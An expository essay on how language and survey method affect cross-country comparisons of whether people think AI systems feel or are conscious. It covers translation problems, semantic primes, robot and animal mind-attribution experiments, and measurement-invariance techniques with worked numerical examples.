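"Feel" covers different meanings in different languages, although it looks like the easiest of the four words. In English, people can feel velvet, a toothache or sadness, and the verb can also express an opinion, as in "I feel that the government should resign." German *fühlen* covers touch, bodily sensation and emotion in much the same way. Italian *sentire* is the ordinary verb for both hearing and feeling, and can also mean smelling. French *sentir* covers smelling and feeling, while *ressentir* is more specific to emotions and pains. Someone who talks to a chatbot through a microphone might therefore answer yes to "Can a chatbot *sentire*?" because they take the verb to mean "hear".

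Nouns can also be hard to translate. AIMS respondents rated how far current AIs "have feelings". A French translator could render "feelings" as *sentiments*, which are emotions and attachments, or *sensations*, which are mostly bodily. A robot with pressure sensors is a better candidate for *sensations* than for *sentiments*, and the opposite may be true of an affectionate chatbot.

Tuominen considers the Classical Greek word for emotion, *pathos*, as a possible general term for felt experience, but rejects it because it also means anything that happens to someone. When Aristotle used the related verb to describe perception, he meant only that the senses receive effects from outside, which is also true of a thermometer.

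### Natural semantic metalanguage

Wierzbicka has proposed a general solution, the "natural semantic metalanguage", which she developed with Cliff Goddard and others. It is a small vocabulary of meanings that, according to its supporters, every language can express. They call these meanings semantic primes and currently count 65, including "someone", "do", "good", "bad", "see", "think", "know", "want" and "feel". Wierzbicka began with 14 in 1972, and the list grew as she and her colleagues tested it.

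The method is to explain complicated words using only primes and a simple shared grammar. For example, Wierzbicka explains someone's "mind" as a part of the person that people can't see and that isn't part of the body. Because of this part, the person can think and know many things. A Dane can compare this with an explanation of *sind* and see where the two differ, without treating either word as the standard.

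Wierzbicka (2019), in *From 'Consciousness' to 'I Think, I Feel, I Know'*, applies the idea to research on consciousness. She advises researchers to replace "consciousness" and "experience", which she considers too specific to English, with words like "think", "know" and "feel". A survey that followed this advice might ask "Can this AI know something?", "Can it feel something?" and "Can it feel something bad?". The last question comes close to asking about sentience and uses much plainer words than the AIMS definition.

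The universal vocabulary may give a good question about sentience but not about phenomenal consciousness. According to Sytsma and Fischer, Wierzbicka holds that no word in any known language covers both what people see and what they feel, and that phenomenal consciousness is a philosopher's construct. If she is right, nobody can ask about it with one simple word. A researcher could ask separately whether an AI sees, hears and feels, but many people would say that a camera sees, so a yes might not mean they think the AI is phenomenally conscious.

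The philosopher David Chalmers, whose work prompted Wierzbicka's paper, disagrees that the word is missing. He says that in his dialect of English "experience" covers both, since one can experience disappointment and experience a concert. Sytsma and Fischer answer that a concert is a public event, and that only someone already steeped in philosophy of mind would take "experience" to refer to the seeing and hearing involved. Their corpus results support them on how often people use the word this way, but don't show that Chalmers and others can't.

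Linguists also dispute whether the primes are universal. In her 65-prime account, Wierzbicka lists fieldworkers who say that Yucatec Maya, Nepali, Pirahã and Dalabon each lack a word for at least one of them. Olesya Khanina has made similar claims about languages as familiar as Spanish. Wierzbicka and her colleagues have published replies in each case, but their theory is difficult to refute because they allow a prime to be a word, part of a word or a fixed phrase, and to have several variants within one language. Nicholas Evans, who made the claim about Dalabon, still thinks the programme has gone further than any other towards a set of basic meanings valid across languages.

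Other critics reject the method rather than the list. Asifa Majid, who compares languages partly with pictures and video clips, notes that only the programme's practitioners insist on one of its key requirements. Wierzbicka replies that nobody can film a soul. That is a fair point about souls and minds, but it doesn't show that verbal definitions are accurate.

Even if all 65 primes are universal, survey researchers face a more practical difficulty. Primes are particular meanings of words, so Italian can express the prime "feel" with *sentire* even though the verb also means "hear". A linguist can specify the intended meaning, but a respondent has to work it out from the rest of the question. Adding an object helps, because *sentire dolore* can only mean feeling pain. Choosing such phrases is an ordinary part of writing a questionnaire and doesn't require accepting Wierzbicka's theory.

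### From a missing word to a missing concept

A lexical gap on its own is poor evidence that people lack an idea. Modern English has no common word for the day after tomorrow, like the German *übermorgen*, but English speakers still make plans for that day. Wilkes acknowledges this, calling it a boring truth that every language lacks some terms that others have. She adds that science often needs concepts, such as the electron, that no everyday language had a word for.

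The lack of a word is better evidence of a missing concept for consciousness than for most things, because philosophers so often describe consciousness as obvious. Wilkes observes that they treat it as more like "tiger" than "electron", something that people can recognise without a theory. If so, it is odd that the ancient Greeks had no word for it. Sytsma and Fischer argue that if phenomenal consciousness were an obvious and central part of everyone's life, ordinary people would have a concept of it and a word for that concept. In English the best candidate is "experience", but people hardly ever use the word in that sense, so Sytsma and Fischer see reason to doubt that most people have the concept.

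The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people who have a concept will have a word for it. People may not name something that every awake person has, because they rarely need to distinguish those who have it from those who don't. Sytsma and Fischer acknowledge this possibility, and also that another language might have the word that English lacks. Talking machines could create a need for the distinction, because they converse but may have no inner life. Chalmers objects instead that most words in this area have several meanings, so a concept can exist even if no word expresses only that concept.

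Ancient philosophy also shows that people can say a lot about consciousness without a word for it. Hacker, in *The Sad and Sorry History of Consciousness*, points out that the ancients had no term for consciousness but did ask how we know our own perceptions and thoughts. Tuominen rejects the conclusions others have drawn from the missing term, that ancient philosophers denied the existence of inner feelings and that they had no interest in anything like our problems about consciousness. She says that we have to read their arguments as well as look up their words to find out what they thought.

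Linguists who work on other topics disagree in much the same way. Ray Jackendoff considers the concept of rights universal in human thought although most languages have no word for it, while Wierzbicka does not count a concept as universal unless languages everywhere have words for it. Researchers can check her standard, but it is too strict for deciding what people are able to think. English speakers, for example, can make plans for the day after tomorrow although English has no common single word for it.

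Survey researchers don't need to settle this dispute, because differences in wording can distort a comparison even when everyone has the same concepts. Dictionaries and corpora show where to expect distortion, but rarely how large it will be. Irvine, who wrote another commentary on Chalmers, lists Wilkes's and Wierzbicka's approaches among those that deserve further development, along with experiments designed to track people's intuitions about consciousness. In the best-known experiments, researchers describe a robot and ask whether it sees red or feels pain. This avoids the need for a word like "consciousness", but "see" and "feel" still have to be translated.

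## How people in different countries sort mental states

Researchers can ask about particular states, such as seeing a colour, feeling pain or remembering something, instead of asking about "consciousness", and look at which states people attribute together. Reuter reviews this work in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness* and recommends the approach because English has no everyday word for phenomenal consciousness. When English speakers say that a boxer was "knocked unconscious", they mean that the boxer was no longer awake and responsive.

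How people sort mental states affects comparisons between countries. Suppose people in one country group love and sadness with bodily sensations, while people in another group them with thinking. They could agree that AI systems think and have no bodily sensations, but disagree about whether AI could be sad. The studies so far suggest that people in very different societies separate bodily feeling from thinking, but differ in where they place emotions and how readily they attribute mental states at all.

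### A robot that sees red but feels no pain

*Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009; journal version 2010) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which compared philosophers with people who had little or no training in philosophy. Respondents read about either a human or a simple robot that did not look human. In one story, the human or robot had to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave an electric shock, and the human or robot did not try to move it again.

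Respondents then said whether the human or robot saw red, or felt pain, on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"), with 4 for "not sure". *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (Wyrwa, 2022) lists the average answers.

| | Lay people | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| The human saw red | 5.98 | 5.90 |
| The human felt pain | 6.15 | 6.44 |
| The robot saw red | 5.15 | 3.48 |
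| The robot felt pain | 2.54 | 2.02 |

Philosophers usually class seeing red and feeling pain together, because there is something it is like to do either. Someone who shares this view and believes that a simple robot has no inner life should say that the robot does neither. On average, the philosophers surveyed said this. Lay people said that the robot saw red but did not feel pain, and Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people do not share the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

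The two groups do differ, but less sharply than this suggests. The philosophers' average for the robot seeing red was only half a point below "not sure", and their individual answers varied widely. Like lay people, they were more willing to say that the robot saw red than that it felt pain. But when a project repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy, including this one, lay people were again more likely than philosophers to say that the robot saw red.

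Several critics objected that people may say a robot "sees red" when they only mean that it detects red, as a supermarket scanner detects a barcode. Sytsma's *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* describes how Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this. They gave people an alternative to "saw green" by including "detected green" in a list of statements, and asked them to select every statement that seemed right. 28% (7 of 25 people) selected "saw green" for the robot, compared with 57% (16 of 28) for a human doing the same task.

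Sytsma replied that 57% is strangely low for a human with normal sight who has just picked out the green box. Even fewer people, 50%, said the human had detected green. This suggested that something about the list discouraged people from agreeing with these statements. The statements about seeing and detecting mentioned only "green", while the others mentioned "the green box". The "detected" statement also always came first.

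When Sytsma repeated the experiment with 90 people and a blue box, 42% said that the robot saw blue. Sytsma gave another 100 people a version in which every statement mentioned the box, and slightly more than half said that the robot saw it. Small changes to the answer options can therefore greatly affect the share of people who say that a robot sees.

These replications explain the low figure, but they don't show what people mean by "see". Sytsma thinks people may treat "see" and "detect" as synonyms in this context. If so, someone who says the robot saw the box may mean only that it detected the box, as the critics had suspected.

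### The same experiment across cultures

Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) extended the experiment across cultures in *No Problem*, responding to Chalmers's view that people far beyond philosophy are disposed to find consciousness puzzling. They argued that people can be puzzled by phenomenal consciousness only if they recognise it, and they doubted that most people do.

A follow-up study kept the original four combinations (human or robot, red or pain) and added four that asked whether the human or robot was "experiencing" red or pain. The new word might make people think of phenomenal consciousness even if "seeing" and "feeling" did not. According to Wyrwa, the results matched those of the original study. Lay people tended to say that the robot saw and experienced red, but were reluctant to say that it felt or experienced pain.

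The new wording may not have been a better test. The corpus study of the word "experience" found that Americans rarely use the noun in the philosophers' sense. "Experiencing red" is also an odd phrase in ordinary English, and some people may have read it as a pompous way of saying "seeing red". The answers would be even harder to interpret in a language with no close match for "experience".

In *Is the hard problem of consciousness universal?*, Chalmers made a different objection. Even if people have no single concept that covers every conscious state, they may have separate concepts of what pain is like, what seeing red is like, and so on. Wyrwa accepts that this is possible, but points out that many scholars have claimed that consciousness in general is obvious to everyone, so the general concept is the one to test for.

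Wyrwa doubts that anyone has properly tested whether people group mental states together because there is something it is like to be in them. Researchers would need to ask about every main type of conscious state, as well as mental states that are not conscious. People might group pain and seeing red together for other reasons, for example because both are automatic and carry information that could matter for survival. Wyrwa tabulated the states used in 16 papers and found that none had asked about thoughts or the sense of self.

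Researchers still don't know whether lay people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, in English or any other language. They have better evidence for the narrower claim that lay people readily say a simple robot can see, but not that it can feel pain. Sytsma and Ozdemir's results suggest that this pattern extends beyond the people in the original study. This is some evidence that people in different countries share a core way of sorting mental states, but it covers only two states.

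### Where people think pain is

Sytsma and Machery first explained the difference between red and pain by valence, or whether a state feels pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant and seeing red is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so on this account lay people were using a concept closer to sentience than to phenomenal consciousness. Their finding that people also denied that the robot felt anger fits this explanation.

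Sytsma later replaced this account with one in which people think of colours as belonging to objects and pains as belonging to injured parts of the body. On the newer account, a robot with a camera can see the red that belongs to a box, but it presumably has no flesh where a pain could be.

Reuter describes some evidence that English speakers think a person can have a pain without feeling it. In one study, people read about soldiers who are badly injured in battle but feel nothing until the fighting is over. About 70% said that an injured soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it. Most philosophers would consider this impossible because they take pain to be a feeling.

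In *Where is your pain?*, Kim, Poth and colleagues investigated whether the bodily view of pain is specific to English speakers. They expected that it was not, because people everywhere seem to feel pain in parts of the body and describe it as being there. They chose South Korea for the comparison because there were several reasons to expect a difference. One was *hwa-byung*, an illness found mainly in middle-aged Korean women that causes chest pain and that doctors associate with suppressed anger.

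In the first study, 190 Americans and 196 South Koreans read a story in their own language about Jack, who feels a dull pain in his left arm. A doctor finds that Jack has a liver infection and that nothing is wrong with his arm. Respondents had to say where the pain was, with options including Jack's liver, his arm and his mind. The pain seems to be in the arm but the damage is in the liver, and a respondent who thinks of pain as a mental state can choose the mind instead.

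Only 4.2% of the Americans and 5.6% of the South Koreans chose the mind, while 77.4% of the Americans and 81.6% of the South Koreans put the pain in the liver or the arm. South Koreans were more likely than Americans to choose the liver, by 13.5 percentage points. Some Americans said they chose the liver because the doctor had the training and had run the tests. Others chose the arm because only Jack could know where it hurt.

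Forcing people to choose one answer might have created opinions they did not hold, so in a second study Kim and colleagues asked 93 people from each country how much they agreed with each possible location, and let them answer "neutral". The results were much the same. Among the Americans, 81.7% agreed with at least one of the two bodily locations, and 10.8% agreed that the pain was in Jack's mind. Among the South Koreans, the figures were 82.8% and 17.2%.

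The gap between 10.8% and 17.2% is not statistically significant, but the two countries may still differ. With samples of this size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3 points higher among Americans to 16 points higher among Koreans. The researchers also recruited the two groups through different websites, and in the first study the Americans were on average 11 years older. But these problems are very unlikely to have produced majorities of around 80% in both countries. The results support a shared view of pain as something in the body, with some disagreement about which part counts.

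Evidence from two countries can't establish that the view is universal, and at least one related argument may not work in other languages. Some philosophers point out that if there is a pain in my finger, and my finger is in my mouth, it sounds wrong to conclude that there is a pain in my mouth. They debate whether this shows that pains are not literally in fingers. Reuter reports that Liu and Klein argue that the puzzle cannot be expressed in Mandarin, although Nie disagrees. A researcher who relies on an English sentence sounding wrong needs to check that its translation sounds wrong too.

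The bodily view could also affect answers about AI. A chatbot has no arm or liver, so someone who holds this view might say that it cannot be in pain without considering whether it has any inner life. The same person might be more open to the chatbot being sad or lonely. Kim and colleagues did not ask about machines, so this is only a possibility.

### Body, heart and mind in five countries

In a study published in 2021, the psychologist Kara Weisman and colleagues asked about a much wider range of mental states in humans, animals and other entities. The participants were 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. According to Inverse, the questions included whether beetles feel love and whether ghosts get hungry.

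Like Gray and colleagues, the researchers used people's answers to work out which abilities belong together, rather than deciding in advance. People can disagree completely about what beetles are capable of and still produce the same groups, as long as their answers about hunger and pain, for example, rise and fall together.

In all five countries, thinking and remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations among both adults and children. This is the best evidence for a shared core, because the samples were varied and the researchers did not impose the division. The division also resembles Gray and colleagues' split between agency and experience.

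Weisman's team found that people in different countries group social and emotional abilities differently, as summarised in *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* by Neldner, Maurits and colleagues. In the United States, China and Thailand, people's answers formed three groups: "body" (such as pain, pleasure and tiredness), "heart" (social and emotional experiences) and "mind" (such as remembering, planning and communicating). In Ghana and Vanuatu there was no separate "heart" group, and answers about social and emotional abilities went partly with the body and partly with the mind.

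In Ghana and Vanuatu, people's answers about the body and the mind predict their answers about emotion better than they do in the United States, China and Thailand. This doesn't mean that people in Ghana and Vanuatu value emotions less or have fewer words for them. Nor is the difference between the West and everywhere else, since Americans resembled Chinese and Thai respondents.

This difference could easily affect surveys about AI. Many people think that AI systems are good at remembering, planning and communicating. Where people group some emotional abilities with these, they might attribute emotions to AI too. Where people treat "heart" as a separate category, they could rate an AI high on "mind" but say it has no emotions. A researcher who averaged pain and love into one "experience" score would then be combining more distinct kinds of mental state in some countries than in others.

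Researchers in another project asked people how children's minds develop, and found more agreement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Across Cultures, People Share Beliefs on How Children’s Minds Grow* reports that people in six countries thought perceptual abilities appear early in life and the abilities to reflect and evaluate come later. Meng, one of the researchers, cautioned that six countries are too few to show that this view is universal, and the same caution applies to a study of five countries.

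### Whether animals think and feel

Neldner and colleagues asked far fewer questions in many more places. They interviewed 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17, and 190 adults, in 33 communities in 15 countries. The sites included cities and villages in Syria, Peru, Japan, Zambia and Germany, and forager communities in Namibia and the Republic of the Congo. The interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. They asked anyone who said yes whether animals think or feel like humans or differently.

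People who knew each community translated "thoughts" and "feelings" into the most suitable local words. Respondents could answer however they liked, and eight trained coders sorted translations of the answers into three categories, such as "no", "partially" and "yes". Respondents therefore didn't have to choose from a foreign set of options, but the coders still had to interpret their answers. The coders agreed almost perfectly on whether people thought animals had thoughts or feelings, but only moderately on whether people thought these were like human ones.

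Nearly everyone granted animals some mental life. The researchers' statistical model gives a child of average age, just under 11, an 88% chance of saying that animals have thoughts and a 97% chance of saying that they have feelings. Children in every community were more likely to attribute feelings than thoughts. The answers to the follow-up question show a much larger gap. These are the estimated chances of each answer for a child of the same age:

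| Compared with humans, animals' ... | Different | Partly the same | The same |
|---|---|---|---|
| thoughts are | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| feelings are | 17% | 18% | 65% |

Neldner and colleagues suggest that people may universally regard human thought as unique, though their own results are a little less uniform. In one rural community in Congo and one in Colombia, children were more likely to say that animals' thoughts are the same as ours than that they are different. Among adults, the estimated chance of answering "different" was 80% in urban communities and 57% in rural ones. Answering "different" also did not necessarily mean judging animals' thoughts inferior. A 16-year-old in a Zambian city said that animals think differently because they don't speak our language, but added that they understand.

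The adult results also depend heavily on the statistical model. The study had only 190 adults, fewer than six per community on average, and some countries had none. The model therefore estimates each community's answers partly from everyone else's. This is a sensible way to handle small samples, but it pulls communities towards the overall average and can make them look more alike than they are.

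Communities disagreed more about how far to attribute mental states. The estimated chance that a child of average age would say animals have thoughts ranged from 24% in one community to 99% in another. Estimates for four-year-olds varied even more. When adults compared animals' feelings with human ones, they were more likely to answer "the same" at 11 sites and "different" at 10.

The Hai//om, foragers in rural Namibia, stand out because their 17-year-olds were more likely to say that animals have no thoughts than that they have them. Hai//om adults were as willing as adults elsewhere to attribute thoughts and feelings, so the community doesn't seem to think that animals are mindless. The researchers mention that Hai//om children tend to hold that nobody can really know what goes on in another's mind. A child who follows that norm may answer "no" because guessing seems improper. This is only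 a suggestion, since the whole Namibian sample had just 25 people. But a survey about AI could have the same problem with respondents who prefer not to speculate about minds.

Neldner and colleagues' results favour a shared core in that people almost everywhere attributed feelings to animals more readily than thoughts, though the levels varied. Americans in the AIMS survey reversed this order for AI, rating current AIs much higher for analytical thinking than for having feelings. A researcher therefore can't predict how people in Syria or Peru will judge a chatbot from how they judge a dog, even if they draw the line between thinking and feeling in the same place.

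### What people say without a list

Anthropologists have often argued for deeper variation. Luhrmann (2021), in *Mind*, accepts that people in every society think, feel, imagine and hope, but writes that societies have different ideas of what thoughts can do and of where the mind ends and the world begins. For example, some people might believe that one person's envy can directly make another ill, yet still give ordinary answers about whether beetles feel hunger, remember things or feel love. Studies that use a fixed list of abilities can show that people sort those abilities in the same way, but not that the list contains everything that matters to them.

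Open questions can bring out ideas that researchers did not think to ask about. In *Interconnected consciousness*, a master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, Hall (2025) asked 125 African participants open questions about what consciousness means, what it is for, and what it would take for AI to have it, then sorted the answers into themes. Unlike the other researchers, Hall used the word "consciousness", but let participants explain it themselves.

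Many of the answers would be familiar to an American researcher. Participants mostly described consciousness as awareness, including perception and recognising oneself, or as thinking, including making decisions and solving problems. Others talked about their view of the world and experiences that went beyond the individual self. Participants said consciousness helps people survive and adapt to change, but also connect with others and find meaning.

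Many participants doubted that AI could be conscious. Their main reasons were that it has no living body, lacks emotional depth and is not part of a culture. Neither the robot experiments nor the animal studies gave people a way to express the last reason. If consciousness depends partly on belonging to a community, an AI could plan, remember and even have sensors that respond to damage without being conscious. A survey that asked only about those abilities would miss this reason for doubt.

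Hall interprets the answers as support for the view that consciousness arises between people, and connects them with African ideas of community such as *ubuntu*. The study can't show that the answers are distinctively African, because it had no comparison group. Americans who answered the same questions might also mention bodies, emotions and culture. A sample of 125 people also can't represent a continent with more than fifty countries, or show how common each view is. The answers do show that some people judge AI by more than a list of mental abilities. This is a reason to take the possibility of deeper differences between countries seriously, even though the structured studies have mostly found agreement.

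## Testing whether a scale measures the same thing in each country

Even when people in two countries sort mental states in the same way, their answers may not be comparable. For instance, one country's word for "conscious" may be broader than the other's. A researcher can test for this by asking several questions about the same belief. If people in the two countries answer most of the questions alike but one very differently, that question probably means something else in one of the languages.

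Researchers test for measurement invariance, meaning that each question relates to the underlying belief in the same way in every country. In their review of the methods, *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023) stress that invariance makes scores comparable but does not imply that they are equal. Two countries can differ enormously on an invariant scale, and identical averages don't show that a scale measures the same thing in both.

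### How a belief becomes a score

Most of the tests start from an equation for a person's answer to one item:

score = intercept + (loading × latent belief) + error

The latent belief is how strongly the person believes, for example, that AI systems are sentient. The loading is how many points the score rises when the belief is one unit stronger. The intercept is the expected score for someone whose belief is at zero, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misclick. Beliefs have no natural zero or unit, so researchers choose them, often by setting one country's average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

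Each country has its own intercept and loading for each item, and these can differ even when beliefs don't. Suppose that on a convenient scale the average belief is 1.0 in both country A and country B, and that the item "AI is conscious" has a loading of 0.8 in both. A's word for "conscious" implies inner feeling and B's also means "alert", so the intercept is 1.2 in A and 1.9 in B. The errors average out to zero, and the expected scores are:

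- A: 1.2 + (0.8 × 1.0) = 2.0
- B: 1.9 + (0.8 × 1.0) = 2.7

Pollsters would report a gap of 0.7 points although the two populations believe the same thing.

Other items can expose the problem. The table adds three whose translations work equally well in both countries.

| Item | Loading | Intercept in A | Intercept in B | Average score in A | Average score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is conscious | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
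| AI has feelings | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| AI can suffer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| AI can enjoy things | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

If people in B had a stronger belief in AI sentience, they would score higher on every item. To explain the gap on "is conscious", their average belief would have to be 0.875 units higher (0.7 ÷ 0.8). They would then also score 0.79 points higher than people in A on "has feelings", 0.61 higher on "can suffer" and 0.70 higher on "can enjoy things". But the two groups score the same on those three items, so the gap probably comes from the "is conscious" item itself rather than from a difference in belief.

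Averaging the four items, as many researchers do, shrinks the false gap but doesn't remove it. A's average is 1.85 and B's is 2.025.

### Three levels of invariance

Researchers distinguish three main levels, each of which includes the requirements of the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items go with which latent variable | how people group the items, but no scores |
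| Metric | also the loadings | how strongly the belief goes with other things |
| Scalar | also the intercepts | average beliefs |

Weisman's five-country study suggests how configural invariance could fail. A questionnaire with a separate "heart" score would probably not fit answers from Ghana or Vanuatu, so researchers would have no common "heart" score to compare across countries.

Metric invariance matters when researchers compare a belief's associations across countries. Say each extra hour of daily chatbot use goes with a belief that is 0.5 units stronger in both countries. If an item has a loading of 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B, scores on it would rise by 0.40 points per hour in A but only 0.15 in B. A researcher could wrongly conclude that chatbot use matters less in B. Equal loadings prevent this mistake, but not every mistake about associations. If heavy users understand the word "conscious"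 differently from other people, the item will give misleading results even within one country.

Comparing countries' averages requires scalar invariance, because a difference in intercepts looks just like a difference in belief on the affected item. Most claims people want to make about AI and public opinion compare averages, such as "Indians are more likely than Germans to think that AI is conscious."

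Even scalar invariance may not be enough to compare average beliefs using yes/no questions, which are common in surveys about AI. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) show in *Does strict invariance matter?* that it is enough when items have several ordered answers and the model is correctly specified, but not when items have only two answers. A person says "yes" when belief and random error together pass some threshold. If answers in one country contain more random error, the share of people who say "yes" can differ between countries even though the average belief and the threshold are the same.

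### Fitting the models and judging the fit

The usual procedure is multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers using this method specify in advance which items belong to which latent variable, whereas Gray and colleagues used the ratings to find out which mental capacities went together. The equation for a single answer then implies what the averages and correlations in the data should be. For example, the covariance between two items (roughly, how much they rise and fall together) should equal the product of their loadings times the variance of the belief. A computer finds the loadings and intercepts that bring these predictions closest to the real data and reports the remaining difference.

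Researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. If it fits well enough, they conclude that configural invariance holds. They then test metric invariance by forcing the loadings to be equal and checking how much worse the model fits. Finally, they force the intercepts to be equal too. In the four-item example, this last step would make the fit worse, because no single set of intercepts could account for both B's high score on "is conscious" and its ordinary scores on the other three items.

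Some loss of fit is inevitable, so researchers need a rule for how much to tolerate. The chi-square test checks whether the loss is larger than chance would produce. It becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so in a survey of thousands of people it rejects models over trivial differences. Most researchers now use fit indices instead. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which the items are unrelated, and a perfect score is 1. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit while taking the model's complexity into account, and a perfect score is 0.

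Cheung and Rensvold (2002) and Chen (2007) studied these indices using simulated data, and researchers drew on their results for the rule that CFI should not fall by more than about .01 at each step. Chen also suggested a limit of .015 on the rise in RMSEA. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017), a study of why people do small paid tasks online, applies Chen's limits to samples of more than 300 people.

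Of two recent surveys, one passed the test for scalar invariance and the other failed. *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) reports a test of a scale of digital media and information literacy in the United States and Singapore. CFI fell by .0032 when the loadings were held equal across the two countries and by .0079 when the intercepts were held equal too, so the scale passed at all three levels. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Metric invariance held, but CFI fell by .015 at the scalar step.

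Jungherr and colleagues therefore relied on associations within countries, such as the finding that people who see AI as beneficial are more supportive of its military use. They could also report that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular use in all nine countries. Unlike a ranking of the nine countries by overall support, this finding rests on comparing items within each country, so it doesn't depend on respondents in China and Finland using the scale the same way.

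The difference between .0079 and .015 is not very large, and the .01 cut-off between them is a convention. Such conventions help prevent researchers from choosing a rule after seeing the result. Researchers who compare dozens of countries sometimes allow larger changes, because small discrepancies accumulate.

They also don't show whether the starting model was adequate. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers often test this configural model inadequately and then base the rest of the analysis on it. A pooled test can hide poor fit in particular countries. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed data from 68 countries and regions on a 12-item scale of trust in scientists, and found support for configural and metric invariance across the whole sample. When they fitted the same model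 to each country separately, using survey weights, only 37 of the 68 met a fairly lenient standard, compared with 56 without the weights.

### What researchers do when an item fails

Scalar invariance rarely holds across many countries. Researchers can settle for partial invariance, letting the items that don't fit have different intercepts or loadings in different countries. In the example, a researcher would let "is conscious" have a different intercept in B and estimate average beliefs while keeping the loadings and intercepts of the other three items equal across countries. The estimated averages would then correctly be the same in both countries.

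Leitgöb and colleagues say that partial invariance usually requires at least two items with equal loadings and intercepts across countries. They report that some studies found this insufficient, while a more detailed simulation found that it works under various conditions. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* recommends that researchers who rely on partial invariance compare the averages estimated by the model, because a simple average of the items still includes the faulty one.

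Researchers in educational testing call the same problem differential item functioning, which means that people with the same latent belief but from different groups tend to answer an item differently. It is uniform when the gap is the same at every level of belief, as with the 0.7 points on "is conscious", and non-uniform when the loadings differ, so that the gap widens or narrows as belief changes. One way to look for uniform differences is to fit a single model to everyone and test whether a person's country helps predict their answer to an item after accounting for their belief. This needs smaller samples than fitting a full model for each country.

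With thirty countries and ten items, there are too many possible exceptions to check by hand. Asparouhov and Muthén's alignment method (2014) automates the search, starting from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. Because none of these are held equal across countries, the model fits equally well whatever average and spread of belief each country is assigned. The method then finds the averages and spreads that leave the fewest differences between countries' loadings and intercepts, penalizing one large difference less than several small ones.

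In the example, setting the average beliefs equal leaves a discrepancy of 0.7 on one item and none on the others. Assuming instead that the average belief is 0.2 units higher in B reduces that discrepancy to 0.54 but creates discrepancies of 0.18, 0.14 and 0.16 on the other items. Alignment would give equal averages, which is correct in this case.

Alignment gives the correct answer here because three of the four translations were good. If B scored higher on two items and the same as A on the other two, two explanations would be equally simple. Beliefs could be the same in both countries, with B's words for the first two items too broad. Or people in B could believe more strongly, with B's words for the other two items too narrow. Only someone who knows the language could say which is more plausible. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a rule of thumb is that alignment should work when fewer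 than 20% of the loadings and intercepts differ. It can work when far more differ, but only if the simplest explanation of the data happens to be true.

One alternative they describe is Bayesian approximate invariance, which lets every loading and intercept vary slightly and suits data with many small differences that cancel out. Other methods look for clusters of countries that share the same loadings and intercepts. These would be a natural choice if, say, languages descended from Latin handled "conscious" one way and Slavic languages another.

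Yang and Ma's reanalysis shows that it can be hard to tell how much a correction has changed country rankings. Scalar invariance failed for the trust scale, and alignment gave usable results for only two of its four parts. When Yang and Ma compared the aligned scores from those two parts with the original scores, 62 of the 68 countries changed rank, typically by 3 places and in one case by 15. But 62 countries also changed rank when they used uncorrected scores from the same two parts. Between the uncorrected and aligned versions of the shorter scale, only 36 countries changed rank, typically by one place. Most of the changes in rank therefore came from dropping the other two parts. The overall order was very similar in every version, so the choice of version would rarely have misled a reader about whether a country was near the top or the bottom.

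### Response styles

A mistranslated word usually affects one item, but a response style can affect all of them at once.

The best-known is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. Suppose all four items in the example are translated perfectly and average belief is the same in both countries, but people in B rate their agreement with any statement 0.4 points higher. If their average belief were instead half a unit stronger, they would score 0.40, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.40 points higher on the four items. The two patterns differ by at most 0.05 points on any item, so the scale would almost certainly pass a test of scalar invariance, and the researcher would report a difference in belief that doesn't exist.

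Including statements that point in opposite directions helps correct for some respondents' tendency to agree with any statement. Someone who agrees with everything will agree both that "AI has feelings" and that "AI feels nothing". When the researcher reverses the scores on the second kind of statement, the extra agreement cancels out, as long as there are equal numbers of each kind. But negative statements confuse some respondents and may be harder to translate naturally.

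Other people habitually choose the ends of the scale. Suppose that in each of two countries, 70% of people lean towards "no" and 30% towards "yes" on a five-point scale. If everyone in the first country chooses 2 or 4, the average is 2.6. If everyone in the second chooses 1 or 5, it is 2.2. The second country looks more sceptical, although the same share of people lean each way. Counting how many people fall on each side of the midpoint would remove this difference, but would not correct for acquiescence.

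Researchers can also subtract each person's average answer across a long and varied questionnaire, which leaves only how they rated each item relative to the others. This removes much of the response style, but also any real difference in the overall level, which is often what people want to know. Response style has less effect on how items rank within a country. If respondents everywhere rate AI higher for thinking than for feeling, a general habit of agreeing can't explain the difference.

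People may also answer differently depending on whether an interviewer is present. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives an example from the European Social Survey, which normally sends interviewers to people's homes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 9 of the 31 countries in one round switched to self-completed questionnaires. Reported trust in other people and in politics fell sharply in those countries and recovered in the next round. Countries that kept their interviewers saw no such drop. Countries did not switch at random, but the timing makes it unlikely that trust itself fell and recovered.

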